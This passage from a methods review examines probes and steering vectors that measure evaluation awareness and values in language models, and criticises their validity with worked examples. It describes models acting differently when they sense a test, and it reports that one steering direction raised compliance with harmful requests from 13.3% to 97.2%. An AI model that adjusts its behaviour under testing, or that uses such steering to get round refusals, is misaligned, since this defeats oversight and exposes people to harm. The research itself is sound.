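In the earlier example with h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), w·h is 1.5 and w·w is 1.89, so h′ is about (−0.29, −1.60, 1.37). The product w·h′ is zero for this and every other input, so the probe gives a constant reading. If the model still behaves as before, its behaviour didn't depend on what this probe was reading. The property may also lie along other directions, so a thorough test trains a new probe on the modified activations and repeats the removal. It also removes random directions for comparison, since any damage to the activations can change behaviour.

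Recent work on evaluation awareness has found similar gaps. Nayan and colleagues report that probes kept an AUC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgments below chance. The models may have had the information and failed to use it, or the probes may have relied on surface cues that survived the rewrite. Noël separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993 from word counts alone in the original version of one dataset that Nayan and colleagues used.

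Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's readings with what the models wrote. For each of six models, GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses to MASK items on a scale from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being tested) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it thinks so). The absolute rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's readings stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions.

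These correlations could not be very high because between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's responses scored 0. If the 6.1% of responses that score above 0 all get the same rating, even a probe that ranks every one of them at the top reaches a correlation of only about 0.41. If only 0.17% score above 0, the maximum is 0.07. All the prompts were test items, so the comparison could not show whether the probe predicts differences between tests and ordinary use. The probe's failure to beat random directions is therefore only weak evidence against it.

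Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed what models wrote. At the most effective settings, the average rating rose by about 0.2 points in one model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in a third. This shows that the models can respond to the direction, but not that they normally do. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as an average activation, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. Nayan and colleagues found that adding their directions changed behaviour in three tasks while random directions did not, so general disruption is a less likely explanation for their results.

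Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model uses it. Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues found a direction whose removal suppressed evaluation-aware behaviour, but in a model they had trained to show that behaviour. A model without such training might not depend on any single direction.

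## Value probes trained on activations

Value probes trained on activations face two problems discussed earlier. There are no right answers to check a probe's readings against, and a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the value it is meant to detect. *BACH-V* is a useful case because it tests such probes in several ways. It covers ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity, courage and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

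### Training probes on relevance scores

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences that contain the value's name and 400 unrelated to it. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and these explanations became the training texts. GPT-4o scored each word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evokes the value in context. The labels are noisy: in one text about patriotism, "patriotism" scored 6, but "this" scored 3, the same as "loyalty".

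The probe predicts a token's score from x, the output of the MLP at one layer:

P(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

The researchers fitted a separate probe for every value and layer on 90% of the texts. They then chose layers where the probes' predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores on the other 10%, such as layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The reading for a whole text is the average over its tokens.

This average measures how densely a text refers to a value. If five tokens in a 100-token story score 5 and the rest score 0, the reading is 0.25, even if the story is about courage. Readings can therefore be compared between texts of the same kind, but not between a story and a definition.

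### Comparing matching and non-matching texts

To check that each probe responds to its own value, *BACH-V* applies every probe to the texts for every value. The results form a matrix like this invented one:

| Probe | Curiosity texts | Courage texts | Rest texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Courage | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rest | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The matching pairs lie on the diagonal of the matrix. One way to summarize it is to subtract the highest non-matching reading from the matching reading, then divide by the matching reading. For curiosity, this gives (2.4 − 1.5)/2.4 = 0.38. In all six models, the matching readings were significantly higher than the others.

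A probe that responded to any talk of values would fail this test, because its readings would be about the same in every column. Control tasks with random labels could not detect that fault, since they test for memorisation. But a probe that only recognised the word "curiosity" would pass, because all the relevant sentences contain the value's name and their explanations often repeat it.

### From descriptions to events and decisions

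The next test applied the same probes to concrete events, some of them stories by GPT-4o and others taken from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. The matching probes again gave the highest readings in all six models, so they seem to respond to more than the value's name. However, a few of the events do name the value, including one that describes a power grid as "not a system at rest".

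GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated how relevant each value was to the events, and their ratings agreed closely with the probes' readings. This agreement supports the probes as measures of what a text is about. It is less encouraging for measuring a model's own values, because there is no obvious reason why a small Qwen model's values should match three other models' relevance ratings.

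The transfer to decisions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers gave the model a story, told it to analyse the content "only from the perspective of human-value", and applied the probes to the analysis. Under that instruction the model is likely to name values, so its analysis resembles the training texts. *BACH-V* does not report whether a higher reading on the courage probe makes a model more likely to choose the courageous action.

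The probing experiments test only one part of expressiveness, whether the reading rises when a text concerns the value. They don't test whether the reading predicts behaviour. They also don't test robustness, since nobody reworded, translated or reformatted a text to see whether its reading stayed the same.

### Steering as evidence

The researchers also steered the models, which means that they added the probe's direction to the activations while the model read a text:

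x′ = x + αkw

The constant k sets the scale, and α controls the strength and sign. Given an event, the model classified the text as related or unrelated to the value. The researchers had left out events that the model already classified with near certainty, so the average probability of "related" was about 50% without steering. This probability rose when α was positive and fell when α was negative.

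Steering also changed choices. In one story, an exhausted person has promised to go hiking with a friend. Without steering, Llama-3-8B chose to keep the promise, but with the direction for rest added, it chose to explain the need for rest and reschedule.

For abstract descriptions of values, the average stayed near 50% at every steering strength. *BACH-V* suggests that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model, but also mentions a simpler explanation, that the model already gave these texts probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "related". For an event at 50%, the probability rises to 73%. If half the descriptions start at 99% and half at 1%, they rise to 99.6% and 2.7%, and the average moves only from 50% to 51%. The same steering would therefore appear to have a strong effect on events and almost none on descriptions. A fair comparison would use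 descriptions that start near 50%, or measure the shift in log-odds.

The results for choices have a different problem. GPT-4o's instructions for writing the stories made option A the action that reflects the value, so a direction that only made the model more likely to answer A would have produced the same shift. Similarly, a general push towards "yes" would have made more events seem related to the value. Swapping the options would test the first explanation, and adding the direction for curiosity while asking about courage would test the second. The published results include neither control.

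Even if steering passed both tests, it would show only that the direction can influence choices, not that the probe's reading without steering reveals a preference. Adding the direction for rest may work like a reminder, just as hearing the word "rest" may make a person quicker to cancel a hike, whatever their values.

### Value discussed or value held?

The main difficulty is that GPT-4o labeled each word by how strongly it relates to curiosity, so an essay on the dangers of curiosity should score as high as one praising it. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would detect when a text discusses curiosity, but not whether the text presents it favorably, let alone whether the model values it.

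One steering example illustrates this with a story about a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by her ego. Without steering, Qwen3-8B's answer was that the text was unrelated to courage. With the courage direction added, its answer was that the text was related, because it contrasts courage with ego. The direction apparently made courage more prominent without leading the model to describe the scientist as braver. This is a single example, but it is what one would expect from relevance labels.

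A better test would compare texts that endorse a value, reject it or merely mention it. The texts should share as many words as possible, because otherwise a probe could pass by detecting positive language. Four sentences are enough to show the idea:

| | With curiosity | Without curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | "People are wiser with curiosity." (endorses) | "People are wiser without curiosity." (rejects) |
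| Negative wording | "People are unhappier with curiosity." (rejects) | "People are unhappier without curiosity." (endorses) |

The measure is the probe's average reading for the two endorsing sentences minus its average for the two rejecting ones. A probe that responds only to "wiser" or only to "without" gets zero, because each word occurs once in each group. To get a positive result, the probe has to read an activation in which the model has combined the two words. The neutral mention is a sentence such as "The word 'curiosity' has nine letters".

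This still measures the attitude of a text, which may have nothing to do with the attitude of the model reading it. Separating the two requires changing the model. Nie and colleagues, for instance, trained models to give statements about one value the lowest rating. One could apply the probe to such a model and to a version trained on unchanged ratings, using the same texts for both. These are the expected results:

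| What the probe tracks | Endorsing text | Rejecting text | Neutral mention | Same texts, model trained against curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | High | High | High | No change |
| The text's attitude | High | Low | In between | No change |
| The model's own value | Same for all | Same for all | Same for all | Lower |

The last column needs a check, because training can also move the activations so far that the old probe no longer works. This would be less likely if the probe still separated texts about curiosity from unrelated ones.

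None of the four studies in this section includes the three-way comparison among its main results, though others may have run it. Until someone runs it on the *BACH-V* probes, it is safest to interpret their readings as measures of how relevant a text is to a value.

### Following values through a conversation

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to track values over ten-turn conversations. One model plays the user and another the assistant, in situations such as deciding whether to leave a stable job for one with more freedom. The probe gives ten scores at once, one for each basic value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The study follows two pairs of opposing values: self-direction against security, and universalism against power.

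The labels come from three existing datasets. ValueNet has 21,374 short scenarios, each a positive or negative example of one value. ValueEval supplied 9,244 arguments labelled with the values behind them, and FULCRA supplied 36,783 model-written texts with a score for each value. Liscio and colleagues limited the FULCRA scores to between −1 and 1, then rescaled them to between 0 and 1, like the other labels.

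The probe's training labels from FULCRA and ValueEval differ in meaning. If a negative FULCRA score means that a text opposes a value, as the range suggests, a strongly opposing text gets 0 after rescaling and an unrelated text gets 0.5. In ValueEval, an unrelated argument gets 0. The FULCRA labels would therefore distinguish support for a value from opposition to it, while the ValueEval labels only show whether the value is present.

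On the yes-or-no labels, the probe's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC for truth probes) was 0.82 to 0.84 in the three assistant models. On the FULCRA scores, the Spearman rank correlation was 0.65 to 0.66. These are averages, and the results varied widely between values. In Qwen3-14B, the rank correlation was 0.80 for conformity and 0.05 for achievement. Among the four values in the conversations, it was 0.76 for security, 0.60 for universalism, 0.50 for self-direction and only 0.24 for power, so the results for universalism against power depend on one rather poor measurement.

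After each reply, Liscio and colleagues ran the whole conversation through the assistant model again, without steering, and took the activation at the last token. They standardised the scores and subtracted one value from its opposite:

A = z(self-direction) − z(security)

If A falls from 0.8 to 0.3, self-direction may have become weaker, security may have become stronger, or both.

The probe's reading is best understood as a measure of the values expressed in the conversation so far, and it can't be clearly attributed to either the user or the assistant. The last activation can contain information from both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, and the training labels describe what a text expresses, regardless of who is speaking.

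The ambiguity affects the results. In one condition, Qwen3-14B had instructions to favour self-direction while the user model argued for security. The probe's average reading was 2.10 after the first turn, in which the user's message was fixed in advance, and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Liscio and colleagues attribute this drop to the instructions' fading effect on the assistant. But the user had also started arguing for security, and the text that the probe read included those arguments. Keeping the user's messages and replacing the assistant's replies with neutral ones would show how much of the drop comes from the user alone.

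A second problem is that a value reading can move as intended while the conversation becomes useless. This happened when the researchers steered the assistant with a vector, rather than instructions, and computed that vector from the probe's training texts. When both the vector and the user pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards security, the reading moved a further 0.48 in that direction between the first and last turns, but the replies degenerated into repetition. Another model rated their coherence at 28.5 out of 100, compared with 92.9 without any steering.

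The study tests expressiveness, and pressure from the user generally moved the probe's readings in the expected direction. It does not establish robustness, because the researchers ran each conversation with five random seeds but did not compare reworded versions of it. They also note that they trained the probe on separate texts and never validated it against human judgments of the conversations.

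### Does a persona move the same direction?

The questionnaire studies did not settle whether a persona changes a model's values or only the role it plays. Another way to approach this question is to check whether the persona acts along the same direction in the model's activations as its default behaviour. If it does, persona tests are informative about the default behaviour, but if it acts along a separate direction, they may not be very informative.

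Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two for Schwartz's ten values. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, once with no instructions and once with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, such as "You value Stimulation." GPT-4o-mini rated each answer on a five-step scale from strongly opposing the value to strongly supporting it. Han and colleagues then divided the answers into those that express the value and those that do not, and subtracted the mean activations:

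v = mean(answers that express the value) − mean(answers that do not)

The answers without instructions give the "intrinsic" vector, and those with instructions give the "prompted" one.

These labels are closer than relevance scores to measuring whether the model holds a value, because they describe the attitude its own answers take toward that value. For achievement, one answer in the "expressed" set explains how to earn a higher salary, while one in the other set advises a user to stop measuring self-worth by productivity. Both answers are about achievement but take different sides. However, the two users also asked for different things, so the vector may partly reflect the question. Comparing supporting and opposing answers to the same question would remove this problem.

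The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions. To see what each contributes, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that lies along the other and steered with the remainder. The table shows how much steering raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on a value questionnaire, averaged over ten values and five languages:

| Vector | Multiple choice, 6-point scale | Free text, scored 0–10 |
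|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

In free text, each vector keeps about half its effect when the overlap is removed. In multiple choice, the prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect and the intrinsic vector only 27%. The persona-specific part therefore seems to matter most when the model chooses an answer on a scale. Removing the overlap also shortens the vectors, which weakens steering, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between the two formats.

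The persona appears to add, in part, a general willingness to follow instructions. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, even though the values are quite different and some conflict. Steering along the average difference made Llama-3.1-8B far more likely to comply with harmful requests. With a system prompt that encouraged compliance, the success rate on one set of such requests rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

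A persona shifts activations partly along a compliance direction it shares with the model's default and partly in a way specific to that persona. A probe whose reading rises under a persona may be responding to either part. To tell which, one could remove the shared direction from the activations and check whether the reading still rises.

The part the two vectors share looks more like a representation of values. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The shared directions roughly reproduced this arrangement, while the differences between the vectors did not. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as evidence of construct validity, although a model could also learn which values go together just from text about them.

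There is also some evidence from behaviour, beyond answers to questions about values. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, adding the intrinsic vector for power raised Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking score by 6.6%, and adding the one for benevolence lowered it by 3.2%. But this again shows the effect of changing the activations, not that the vector can predict what an unmodified model will do.

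Han and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise answers that express a value. The probes reached an F1 score of about 0.95, but their weights steered the model less well than the difference in means did. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the same steering setting, the difference in means raised the intrinsic questionnaire score by 2.41 points, while the probe's weights raised it by 1.72. The direction that best separates the answers is evidently not the one that most affects them, so a weak steering effect does not prove that a probe is inaccurate.

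To test robustness, the researchers took vectors derived from English answers and used them to steer the models on questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In Qwen2.5-7B, the intrinsic vectors raised the scores in all four languages, by 1.29 to 2.13 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a weaker version of the same steering raised the English score by 0.80 points but lowered the scores in the other four languages, by as much as 1.61 in Korean. The robustness of the steering effect therefore depends on the model. The main experiments do not measure how much a reading changes when someone rewords the text.

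### Values in attention heads

The studies described so far probed whole activation vectors. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, instead probed individual attention heads, the components of each attention layer that independently gather information from earlier positions. They trained one linear probe per head at the last token of a question and answer, for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last three are qualities of writing more than values.

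In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of the heads had a probe accuracy above 0.8 for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. Ma and colleagues then almost switched off the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes for each property and compared this with switching off the same number at random. These are the shares of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that another model judged to have the property:

| Property | Unchanged model | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
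|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| Helpfulness | 85% | 77% | 34% |
| Coherence | 79% | 69% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 90% | 92% | 96% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones for the first three properties. Most studies of activation probes lack this kind of removal test. But the test doesn't show that the heads are specific to values. Switching off the heads for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also affected the other two, and a drop in helpfulness could simply reflect incoherent answers. The pattern also reversed on one benchmark for Llama-3.2-3B, where switching off random heads reduced harmless answers to 24%, while switching off the selected heads reduced them only to 34%.

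Ma and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by testing the models on ordinary text, where switching off the selected heads made no observable difference. Switching off random heads also made none, yet it cut Llama-3.1-8B's honest answers from 61% to 41%. The test on ordinary text may therefore be too insensitive to detect the damage.

The labels also limit what "value" can mean here. For honesty, they separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A head that distinguishes true statements from false ones would score well whether or not honesty is one of the model's values. For harmlessness, the labels mark which of two answers people preferred. Even if both answers in a pair were harmless, or both harmful, one would be labelled harmless and the other harmful.

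Strengthening the selected heads had smaller effects than switching them off. Honest answers rose from 62% to 69% in Yi-1.5-9B, but harmless answers fell from 58% to 57% in Qwen3-8B. Together with the removal results, this is evidence for expressiveness in the sense that the heads affect related behaviour. The main experiments repeat the search in six models but do not test whether a head's reading stays the same when someone rewords an answer without changing its honesty or harmlessness.
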